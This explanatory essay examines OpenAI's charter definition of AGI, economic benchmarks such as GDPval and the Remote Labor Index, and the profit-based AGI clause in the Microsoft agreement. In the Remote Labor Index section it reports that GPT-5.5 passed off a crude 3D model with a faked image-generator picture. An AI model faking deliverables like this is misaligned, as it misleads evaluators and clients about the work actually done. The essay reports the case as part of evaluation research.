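Suppose a company has to process invoices and answer customers' calls, and machines and clerks do both tasks equally well but at different speeds.

| | Invoices per hour | Calls per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per invoice | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 12 | $60 | $0.60 | $5.00 |
| Clerk | 10 | 8 | $20 | $2.00 | $2.50 |

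The machine is faster at both tasks, but the company should use it only for invoices. Having a clerk answer a call costs half as much as using the machine, because machine time is scarce and very valuable for invoices. In an hour, the machine could answer 12 calls or process 100 invoices, so it gives up more than eight invoices for each call. A clerk gives up only 10 invoices to answer 8 calls, or 1.25 per call. Economists say the machine has an absolute advantage at both tasks, while the clerk has a comparative advantage at calls.

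If this company were the whole economy, the machine would outperform humans at all economically valuable work, and people would still be answering every call. Conversely, a machine that answered only 5 calls an hour but cost $5 an hour would handle each call for $1 and replace the clerks without outperforming them on speed. AI Impacts has a similar example, in which AI replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. So outperforming people doesn't imply replacing them, or vice versa. The charter requires only that AI outperform people, unless "outperform" already includes cost, as it does on Todd's reading.

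Comparative advantage gives workers only limited protection. If the machine's rent fell from $60 to $6 an hour, it would answer calls for 50 cents each, and a clerk could compete only by accepting $4 an hour or less. Foresight Institute's post quotes the economist Robin Hanson on a similar scenario, in which machines do almost all jobs for less than it costs a person to live. The post itself suggests building robots whose relative strengths differ from ours, so that people always have a comparative advantage somewhere. This would guarantee that some exchange between people and robots is worthwhile, but not that it pays a living wage.

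Evidence from real occupations also shows that knowing a machine is better at a task isn't enough to predict what will happen to employment or wages. Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers, in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Accounting work became more specialized, so employment fell by 32% while wages rose by 39%. Inventory work became easier to enter, and employment rose by 175% while wages fell by 13%.

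### Weighing the two explanations

The charter does not credit labor economics for its definition. That alone means little, but OpenAI published a document with footnotes in the same month. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave Congress the company's views on April 18 and attached the charter. He called the effect of AI on jobs a "one trillion dollar question". To answer it, he cited forecasts by the World Economic Forum, Gartner and McKinsey, all taken from a chart in *MIT Technology Review*. McKinsey forecast that AI could destroy 400 to 800 million jobs by 2030 and create 555 to 890 million. Clark mentioned neither the task model nor any academic labor economist. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about AI replacing workers when it published the definition, and that its staff were getting their numbers from consultants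 and journalists.

The charter definition partly matches the concepts of labor economics. It compares machines with people at paid or otherwise valuable work, which labor economists also study. But it has no unit of work, price or cost, and "outperform" describes absolute advantage, which economists since David Ricardo have considered the wrong guide to who does which work. Morris and colleagues describe the definition as a "threshold of labor replacement", although it doesn't mention replacement.

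The charter definition doesn't use the method of labor economics. It doesn't include a list of tasks, weights for them or a rule for adding them up. OpenAI did use occupational data seven years later to build its GDPval benchmark.

Economic ideas could still have reached the charter's drafters indirectly. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) connects the charter's wording to older economic concepts of value, including Karl Marx's labor theory of value. The parallel with Marx is weak, because in the version the paper quotes, human labor is the only source of new value and machines only pass on their existing value. Economists' public arguments about automation are a more plausible influence. They were prominent in the years before 2018, and Clark's testimony shows that some version of them had reached OpenAI. These arguments could explain why the drafters thought of AGI in terms of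 work, but Nilsson, MIRI and the surveys explain it equally well and also account for much of the wording.

Labor economics was also an unlikely source for the idea of a machine that outperforms people at most work. *What will remain for people to do* notes that, until recently, many economists dismissed such prospects as fanciful. In 2017, a group of eminent researchers wrote that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction. AI researchers, by contrast, had been proposing versions of the idea since Simon.

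The charter definition therefore most likely came from within the field of AI. A draft of the charter, or the recollection of someone who worked on it, could still show otherwise, and one of the unnamed outsiders who gave feedback may have been an economist. But a labor economist with more say over the sentence would have asked what the machine costs, so any economist's influence was probably limited to the word "economically".

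## Has anyone measured economically valuable work, and has the threshold been met?

In September 2025, seven years after publishing its charter, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark that tests AI models on "economically valuable tasks", nearly the charter's own phrase. Unlike the charter, it lists the tasks and gives each a dollar value. Other organizations have built similar benchmarks. None of these benchmarks, including GDPval, covers enough of the economy to show that AI has met the charter's definition, but GDPval comes close enough to examine in detail.

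### How GDPval selects its occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). The researchers picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, except retail trade, which supplied only four.

To decide which occupations are mostly digital, GDPval took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each task as digital or not. It weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency, and an occupation qualified if its digital tasks carried at least 60% of the weight. For example, if an occupation has three tasks with average ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the first two are digital, the digital share is 1.5 ÷ 2.0, or 75%, so the occupation qualifies.

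Oddly, registered nurses and supervisors of police officers both qualify, although much of nursing is physical. The rule weighs the tasks that O\*NET lists, not the hours people spend on them, so an occupation with many separately listed clerical tasks can pass even if physical work fills most of the day. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the benchmark, describes the 60% cutoff as a starting point.

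Patwardhan and colleagues then compared their digital label with five scores from Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 paper on the task model. The scores measure how much an occupation relies on analysis, dealing with people, routine mental work, routine manual work and non-routine physical work. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on analysis and dealing with people, and lower on routine and manual work. This is a fairly weak check, because the scores and the digital label both come from O\*NET. But OpenAI's researchers did cite labor economists and use their categories, which the charter never did.

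### Writing and grading the tasks

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work the expert produced in response. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one request, in which a touring band's audio technician has to produce a one-page plan of the stage showing every amplifier, microphone and monitor. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

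The dollar value of a task is the time it takes multiplied by the median hourly wage in the occupation:

value of task = expert's hours × median hourly wage

A seven-hour task in an occupation with a median hourly wage of $50 is therefore worth $350. Values in the full set range from $8.53 to about $32,000, with an average of $391. This method values work by what it costs to produce, so a task would be worth twice as much if the expert had taken twice as long. It doesn't measure how much the client benefits.

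For the published results, experts graded 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Each grader worked in the task's occupation, read the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

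Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the expert's. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. If they had chosen winners by coin toss, they would have agreed 50% of the time. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, they rated GPT-5's work better 23% of the time. Averaging nine comparisons per task removes some of this noise, but experienced professionals evidently often disagree about whose work is better.

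### Better, faster or cheaper?

GDPval measures all three senses of "outperform" (quality, speed and cost). GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than the experts and at 1/474 of the cost, but it beat them on quality only 39% of the time.

An employer can't use the output without knowing whether it is any good. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimate how long the work takes if an expert reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough:

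expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. If the expert reviews every GPT-5 attempt and still has to do the task themselves 61% of the time, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This makes the expert 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. The same calculation for cost gives a saving of about 15%.

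With these figures, a model has to win about 28% of the time to save any time, because making and reviewing an attempt takes 28% as long as doing the task. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the experts down. The calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic failures. Experts put about 3% of GPT-5's failures in this category, which includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud.

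### What would a perfect score show?

Suppose a system beat the experts at every GDPval task, and that the tasks represented the 44 occupations perfectly. Patwardhan and colleagues put the total pay of these occupations at about $3 trillion a year. The US wage bill follows from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), which gives 154,187,380 jobs and a mean annual wage of $67,920 for May 2024:

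154,187,380 × $67,920 ≈ $10.47 trillion

$3 trillion ÷ $10.47 trillion ≈ 29%

A perfect score would therefore cover less than a third of American work measured by pay, which isn't "most" on any ordinary reading. The official survey leaves out the self-employed, household workers and most farm workers. Counting them would raise both totals, but farm and household work would add almost nothing to the $3 trillion.

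The listed occupations cover a smaller share of the economy than their nine sectors, which together produce about 76% of GDP. Most pay goes to occupations that aren't on the list, such as home health aides, retail salespeople and fast food workers, three of the largest in the country. GDP also includes income other than pay. Real estate is the biggest of the nine sectors, largely because GDP counts rents, but its five listed occupations earn only about $62 billion, or 2% of the $3 trillion.

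Even 29% is probably too high, because it includes all of the pay in each occupation, while GDPval tests only work that people can do on a computer. If digital tasks made up just 60% of every occupation, the minimum for inclusion, and pay were proportional to O\*NET's ratings, the share would fall to 17%.

Another problem is that Patwardhan and colleagues used total pay to choose the occupations but not to weight the results. General and operations managers together earn $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but each occupation supplies five of the 220 graded tasks. A model that won every task in the 22 occupations with the lowest total pay, and lost all the others, would score 50% while covering only about 13% of the 44 occupations' pay. Nilsson's employment test had the same weakness.

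The tasks are simpler than the jobs they come from. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires a lot of tacit knowledge (things people know but haven't written down), confidential personal data, specialized company software or communication with other people. The model gets one attempt and can't ask questions. The requests also contain nearly everything it needs to know, whereas a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding to write a brief. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, which left it to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem.

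OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that "most jobs are more than just a collection of tasks" that someone can write down. If that is right, even a perfect score on every task in the economy might not show that a system could do most jobs.

### Did OpenAI present GDPval as a test for AGI?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have presented GDPval as a test of the charter definition. In the announcement, OpenAI begins with its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but it describes GDPval as a way to track progress and doesn't give a score that would count as AGI. The GDPval paper instead cites the debate over how AI will affect the labor market as its motive. It argues that statistics on adoption and growth lag behind what AI can do, so testing the models directly gives earlier warning.

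The closest thing to a link between GDPval and AGI is a remark by GDPval's lead author, Tejal Patwardhan, in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Patwardhan called measuring real-world performance "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". GDPval can measure progress in this sense without anyone deciding what score would count as AGI. In the same article, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said the economic value was coming from AI "as a complement to workers", so even within OpenAI people did not read the scores mainly as a count of workers AI could replace.

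### Later scores

Models improved quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared GDPval with two other benchmarks in February 2026 and found very different top scores.

| Benchmark | Work covered | Average human time | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
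| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video and other multimedia projects | 29 hours | 4% |

The GDPval score came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons outright and tied another 14%. Ties don't count as outperforming, but the wins alone make up more than half. So within five months of the benchmark's release, AI was producing better work than experienced professionals most of the time on self-contained office tasks.

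The Remote Labor Index is harder because its tasks are real projects that freelancers completed for clients on Upwork, and many require 3D models, animation or music. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects have a combined value of $143,991. Each has an actual price, so the index can add up the prices of the projects an AI completes successfully, which measures economic value more directly than GDPval's estimates from wages. Its main score, though, is the automation rate, the percentage of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

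The nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed the index with the data company Scale AI. The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index came out and 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the new score, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%. Part of the improvement probably came from giving the AI up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticize its drafts. Companies have released stronger models since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

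Human judgment matters for these scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a crude model and faked a picture with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so its errors were mainly in their absolute scores.

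Scale Labs reports that the human evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because when 97.5% of projects fail, two people who assigned passes and fails at random in those proportions would agree about 95% of the time.

Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and publishes more recent rankings. These compare models only with each other, so they don't show how often a judge would prefer a model's work to a person's. The models are ranked by Elo ratings, as in chess. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866 points, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were within 10 points of it, well inside the margin of error. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the reference point, with a rating fixed at 1600. The 266-point gap implies that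 a judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time.

The human standard is also changing as people start to use AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of expert answers to GDPval's 220 public tasks, one from experts working alone and one from experts using AI. The experts using AI took about 23% less time. GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, matched or beat their answers only about half as often as it matched or beat those of the unaided experts. The exact ratio is uncertain because the judge was another AI, which agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases. The charter doesn't say whether the humans a system must outperform can use AI, and the answer apparently makes a large difference.

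Nobody has shown that AI meets the charter definition. There is good evidence that it produces better work than professionals on most self-contained office tasks, but those tasks come from occupations that account for less than a third of total pay. The Remote Labor Index shows much lower success on another type of computer work, and neither set of tasks includes physical labor. If "work" means only what people can do on a computer, AI is much closer to the threshold, and current models may have reached it. Confirming that would require a weighted sample of all computer work, with tasks as messy as real ones.

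### Should GDP determine which tasks count?

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a competing benchmark, *GDPx*, in November 2026. They called it a mistake to build a general benchmark from GDP shares or O\*NET's list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models bring large returns, not from the economy as a whole. GDPx therefore covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law.

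Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of professional work for AI agents, uses the kind of official economic categories that GDPx rejects.

Kan and colleagues have a good argument if the purpose is to track the best models. GDPval's tasks date from before AI agents were in wide use, and a benchmark on which every leading model does well can't distinguish between those models. But their argument is about where AI companies will make money, while the charter definition is about the work people do, including work like a government clerk's, which has economic value whether or not automating it is very profitable.

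The low scores also don't show how much work AI still can't do. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that current models usually fail, so a system could score zero in law and still handle most of what lawyers do in a normal week. Estimating a share of all work requires choosing typical tasks, and that takes a description of the whole economy such as O\*NET.

The objection to GDP shares is stronger than the objection to O\*NET. GDPval's list includes concierges because it started with sectors, and concierges are among the top digital occupations in a sector with a large share of GDP but a small payroll. Ranking all occupations by their wage bill would have excluded concierges and covered more of the country's pay with the same number of occupations, though it would still have left out unpaid work.

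### What OpenAI has said about AGI

OpenAI's public statements about whether AGI is near have depended very little on these measurements. In 2024, according to press reports, the company adopted an internal scale with five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. At the last stage, AI can do the work of a whole organization. The reported scale described each stage but included no test for deciding when a system had reached it.

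Altman's principles of April 2026 mention AGI much less often than the charter did and don't define it, so they give nothing to measure. By then the term was also losing its role in the contract with Microsoft. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast later that year. No benchmark score could confirm or refute that opinion of the term.

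Brockman was more enthusiastic at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

Brockman cited Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that compares how AI and people perform on unfamiliar problems. He also emphasized that Astra could operate a computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. That ability is relevant to economically valuable work, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure such work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

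Two Australian academics told Information Age that they were unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra matched every human cognitive ability, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This objection is fair if AGI means matching the whole of human intelligence. It is much weaker against the charter definition, because a system could meet that definition while failing at things nobody pays for.

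Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who studies AI evaluation, objected that no definition of AGI was stable enough to support a judgment either way. The charter definition supports her objection, because someone could derive figures of 17%, 29% or 76% of the economy from the same benchmark.

Results on OpenAI's own dataset also gave Brockman's statement little support. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state-of-the-art at professional work. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its version of GDPval that month, Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra did better than Sol on two other tests of office work, involving business software and long professional documents. Its lower GDPval score may be because it did less work per task, taking 24 turns compared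 with Sol's 45.

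## How did a profit figure come to define AGI in the Microsoft agreement?

OpenAI could publish GDPval without deciding what score would count as AGI, but its contract with Microsoft needed a definition because Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights once AGI existed. The profit figure in the 2023 agreement, about $100 billion, was reportedly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive, so it depended on how much they had invested and on what terms. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone based it on what an AGI could do.

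### Capped returns and "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, but its founders soon concluded that donations wouldn't pay for the computing power they needed. In August 2018 Altman sent a term sheet for a new for-profit partnership to Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board that February. The term sheet, later an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, put OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes its warning that people should invest "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

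The version that OpenAI announced in March 2019 had an unusual cap on investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In a 2022 text message to Musk, quoted by The Verge, Altman defended the capped structure as the only way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity".

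A cap limits how much an investor can earn but not its control over the technology, which OpenAI addressed separately when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI needed capital but didn't want to change its focus by building a product, so it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft could therefore profit from technology developed before AGI, while OpenAI would keep the AGI itself.

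The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was probably an easy concession. AGI seemed remote in 2019, so a vague definition carried little risk. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as another exhibit in Musk's case. Its version of the charter definition, which techyes quotes, requires "a highly autonomous system". The singular may have helped Microsoft by making it harder for a collection of specialized programs to qualify.

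### What the 2023 agreement reportedly added

The profit clause is known only from press reports. The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Wired added details in 2025. The Verge's list of trial exhibits, updated through May 1, 2026, includes the 2018 term sheet and the charter, but not the 2023 agreement. OpenAI's filing in the case (OpenAI, 2025) defines AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning a profit threshold or economic value. A prospectus might have described the old terms, but OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for*.

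According to Wired, the agreement let OpenAI's board make two determinations. The board could decide alone that a system met the charter's definition of AGI, and Microsoft could have objected only by suing. The board could also determine that OpenAI had reached "sufficient AGI", meaning a system capable of generating the profits due to investors. This second determination needed Microsoft's consent, which Microsoft could not unreasonably refuse.

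Accounts differ on what each determination would have ended, and only the text of the agreement could settle the question. Wired's Steven Levy wrote that OpenAI needed both before it could withhold new models and leave Microsoft with the older ones. According to other accounts, the charter determination alone was enough to end Microsoft's access to new technology, in which case the finding of sufficient AGI may have governed the remaining financial ties. The Decoder reports that a source quoted by The Information said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, neither determination would have deprived Microsoft of much technology before then.

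### How capped returns add up to a threshold

Suppose an invented company raises money in three rounds and promises each group of investors a different maximum return.

| Round | Amount invested | Cap | Most the investors can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | 100 times | $1 billion |
| Second | $200 million | 20 times | $4 billion |
| Third | $1 billion | 5 times | $5 billion |
| Total | $1.21 billion | | $10 billion |

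If the company defines AGI as a system able to generate everything its investors can receive, the threshold is the total in the last column:

threshold = sum over all rounds of (amount invested × cap)

In this example, the threshold is $10 billion. If the third group had negotiated a cap of 10 times its investment instead of 5, the threshold would be $15 billion, and a system able to earn $12 billion would no longer count as AGI. If donors had paid for everything and expected nothing back, the threshold would be zero, and a spell checker would count as AGI.

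OpenAI's $100 billion figure seems to have come from the total return its investors could receive under its profit caps. A hundredfold return on Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 would also be $100 billion, but that may be a coincidence, because the total covered more than one investor and later investors were supposed to have lower caps.

The number therefore measures what OpenAI promised its investors. It makes sense in a contract meant to let them collect that amount before the nonprofit takes full control of the technology. It is not an estimate of how productive a human-level machine would be.

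### Being able to earn the money and having earned it

The reported wording requires systems with "the ability" to generate the profits, so OpenAI didn't need to have earned them already. According to Wired, it would have needed to show evidence that it could.

Suppose the invented company releases a model that it expects to bring in $3 billion and cost $1.8 billion each year for ten years. The expected profit is $12 billion, so the model could qualify on the day of its release, before earning anything. If the clause required past profits, the company would have to wait more than eight years. OpenAI would also have had a long wait. According to The Decoder, it was losing money when The Information published its report and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

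The difference also matters to investors. In a 2023 passage that Willison reproduces, the financial columnist Matt Levine joked that OpenAI would build a superintelligence, write its investors a check for their capped return and say "bye". Those investors are paid first, but under a clause about ability, they could lose access to the technology before OpenAI had earned most of the forecast profit.

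A clause about past profits would have been easy to manipulate. The 2018 term sheet left OpenAI free to reinvest all of its cash flow in research, and a company that spends everything it earns never reports a profit. Requiring only the ability to earn the profits avoids this problem, but it replaces an accounting question with a prediction about prices, costs and competitors, and the companies might well have disagreed about that prediction.

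### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a public mission alongside its owners' returns. Fortune (2025) reported that the new company could issue traditional equity and that negotiations with Microsoft had taken nearly a year and caused significant tension. Microsoft received a roughly 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI's announcement.

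Traditional shares don't cap what their owners can earn. Once investors held them, there was no longer a maximum total profit on which to base the $100 billion figure.

The new agreement kept AGI as a condition but moved the final decision from the board to an independent expert panel, which would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. So even before the clause disappeared, Microsoft had much less to lose from AGI.

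The companies didn't publish the definition the panel would use. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* refers to the $100 billion threshold as something the companies had "previously" agreed on, which suggests that it no longer applied. But in February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the partnership's terms hadn't changed and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". The statement didn't include the definition.

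The clause ended on April 27, 2026, the day the trial of Musk's lawsuit began. Under the amended deal, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention abolishing the AGI clause, but Willison and The Verge both concluded that the new deal ended it. Field's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (2026) points out that the panel is gone and OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) attributes the changes to a wish for clearer financial terms and more freedom to make deals with others.

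| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have ended | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system meeting the charter definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's license, which covered only earlier technology | Court exhibit and company statement |
| 2023 | Ability to generate about $100 billion, probably as well as the charter definition | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's consent on profits | Access to new models, though accounts differ | Press reports |
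| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue payments, exclusivity and some research rights | Company statement |
| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nobody | Nothing | Company statement |

A dollar limit survived the change. The Information reported in May 2026 that the cap on payments to Microsoft was $38 billion, though Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) could not immediately verify this. OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, and the earlier arrangement had no ceiling, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. At that rate OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue:

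$38 billion ÷ 0.20 = $190 billion

Like the capped returns of 2019, this limits how much an investor can collect, but the parties can now apply the limit without deciding whether anything is AGI.

### Is profit a sign of general ability?

Two hypothetical cases suggest that profit is not a good sign of general ability. If it were, the clause might have been a reasonable definition of AGI despite its origin.

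A laboratory could build a model that does almost all office work better than people, give it away, and earn nothing. A defender of the clause could reply that the model still has the ability to generate profits, because the laboratory could have charged for it. That reply works if the laboratory has no competitors. But if three rivals give away equally good models, nobody can charge much, and the model loses the ability to earn $100 billion even though it is as capable as before.

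Even a little competition can change whether a model counts as AGI. In the earlier example, a model with revenue of $3 billion a year and costs of $1.8 billion would earn $12 billion over ten years, which meets the company's $10 billion standard. If a rival forces the company to cut its price by 20% and sales stay the same, revenue falls to $2.4 billion, annual profit halves and the ten-year total drops to $6 billion. The same model would then no longer qualify as AGI.

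In the other case, a company builds a system that predicts which advertisement each person is most likely to click. The system can't write a letter or add up a bill, but it earns $100 billion over a decade. That sum is plausible, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported net income of about that much for 2024 alone, and most of its revenue came from advertising.

The advertising system may not have counted as AGI under the clause, because profit alone may not have been enough. The Information wrote that AGI would be achieved "only when" systems could generate the profits, which, read literally, makes the profits necessary but not sufficient. If a system also had to meet the charter definition, the advertising system would fail because it does only one kind of work. The free model would still fail on profit. The combined clause would therefore rarely count a narrow system as AGI, but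 it could miss a general one.

Profit is also a poor measure of how much good a system does. The care agency in the earlier example could make at most $13 on an hour of work that was worth $40 to the family. For the US economy as a whole, William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

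At that rate, a system that brought its maker $100 billion in profit would be worth about $4.5 trillion to society as a whole:

$100 billion ÷ 0.022 ≈ $4.5 trillion

At Nordhaus's average rate, a system worth $1 trillion to society would earn its maker only $22 billion, far short of the threshold. If the maker could capture 20% of the benefit, perhaps because it had no serious competitors, $500 billion in total benefit would be enough. Nordhaus's figure averages half a century of very different inventions and counts only profits above a normal return on investment, so it is not a sound basis for predicting OpenAI's profits. The comparison still shows that the same profit can correspond to very different amounts of social value, depending in large part on the maker's market power.

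### Why a contract might use profit anyway

A contract has to work even when the parties disagree, and the charter's ambiguities made the 2019 contract's definition of AGI likely to cause disagreement. The Daily Star calls OpenAI's original clause "neither concrete nor easily observable". Willison also thinks an agreement that depends on AGI needs something "a little more concrete" than the charter.

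The companies' opposing incentives made a vague definition of AGI more of a problem. OpenAI's board could free the company from its obligations to Microsoft by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would gain by denying it for as long as possible, so neither could comfortably leave the judgment to the other. Courts regularly decide disputes about profits but have little experience of deciding whether a machine outperforms humans.

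Companies often handle uncertainty with this kind of substitute. When the buyer and seller of a business disagree about its prospects, the buyer may agree to pay more if the business later reaches a profit target, an arrangement lawyers call an earn-out. The target gives both sides a figure they can look up, even though it doesn't define what a good business is.

I think the clause should be judged more by its purpose than by its accuracy as a definition of AGI, and by that standard it was defensible. It protected Microsoft from a declaration of AGI before any system was valuable enough to pay investors what OpenAI had promised them. But it didn't provide the certainty that usually justifies such a condition. An earn-out normally depends on profits a company has already made, while the reported clause depended on profits a system could make, so the parties would still have had to argue over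 a forecast despite having a precise number.

### Growth and the million-dollar test

Two executives who have worked at Microsoft have proposed other economic tests for AGI. Neither test became part of the agreement, as far as anyone has reported, but both avoid some of its problems.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were "benchmark hacking". He preferred to look for economic growth of around 10% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in just over seven years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

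Growth statistics include the output of every business that uses AI, not just the profits of the company that sells it. If a free model let accountants and engineers produce far more, the gain would not count toward the profit threshold, but much of it would appear in growth statistics. These statistics also come from official statisticians, who have no stake in the contract.

But growth can have other causes. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of oil. Growth could also stay low for years after a system became extremely capable, if businesses were slow to reorganize around it or governments restricted its use. Nadella's test therefore shows whether AI has transformed the economy, and is a late and indirect sign of what AI can do. The test would also have suited Microsoft, which kept its rights as long as nobody could establish that AGI had arrived.

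Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test with a much lower financial target in 2023, the year before he joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. In his "Modern Turing Test", an AI starts with $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, write advertisements and respond to what customers do, with only limited human help. Suleyman meant the test to detect "artificial capable intelligence", a stage on the way to AGI.

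In Suleyman's test, the AI makes the money itself. Under the profit clause, OpenAI's employees could set prices, negotiate with customers and cut costs, and their work would contribute to the profits used to judge the system. Earning the smaller sum in Suleyman's test is therefore better evidence of an AI's ability than a company earning $100 billion. Morris and colleagues praised the test for using a complex, realistic task, but thought it narrower than the charter definition and worried that an AI told only to make money might do so harmfully.

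Luck is another difficulty. Suppose an incompetent AI stakes everything on a gamble that has a 10% chance of multiplying its money by ten. If a company runs ten copies independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

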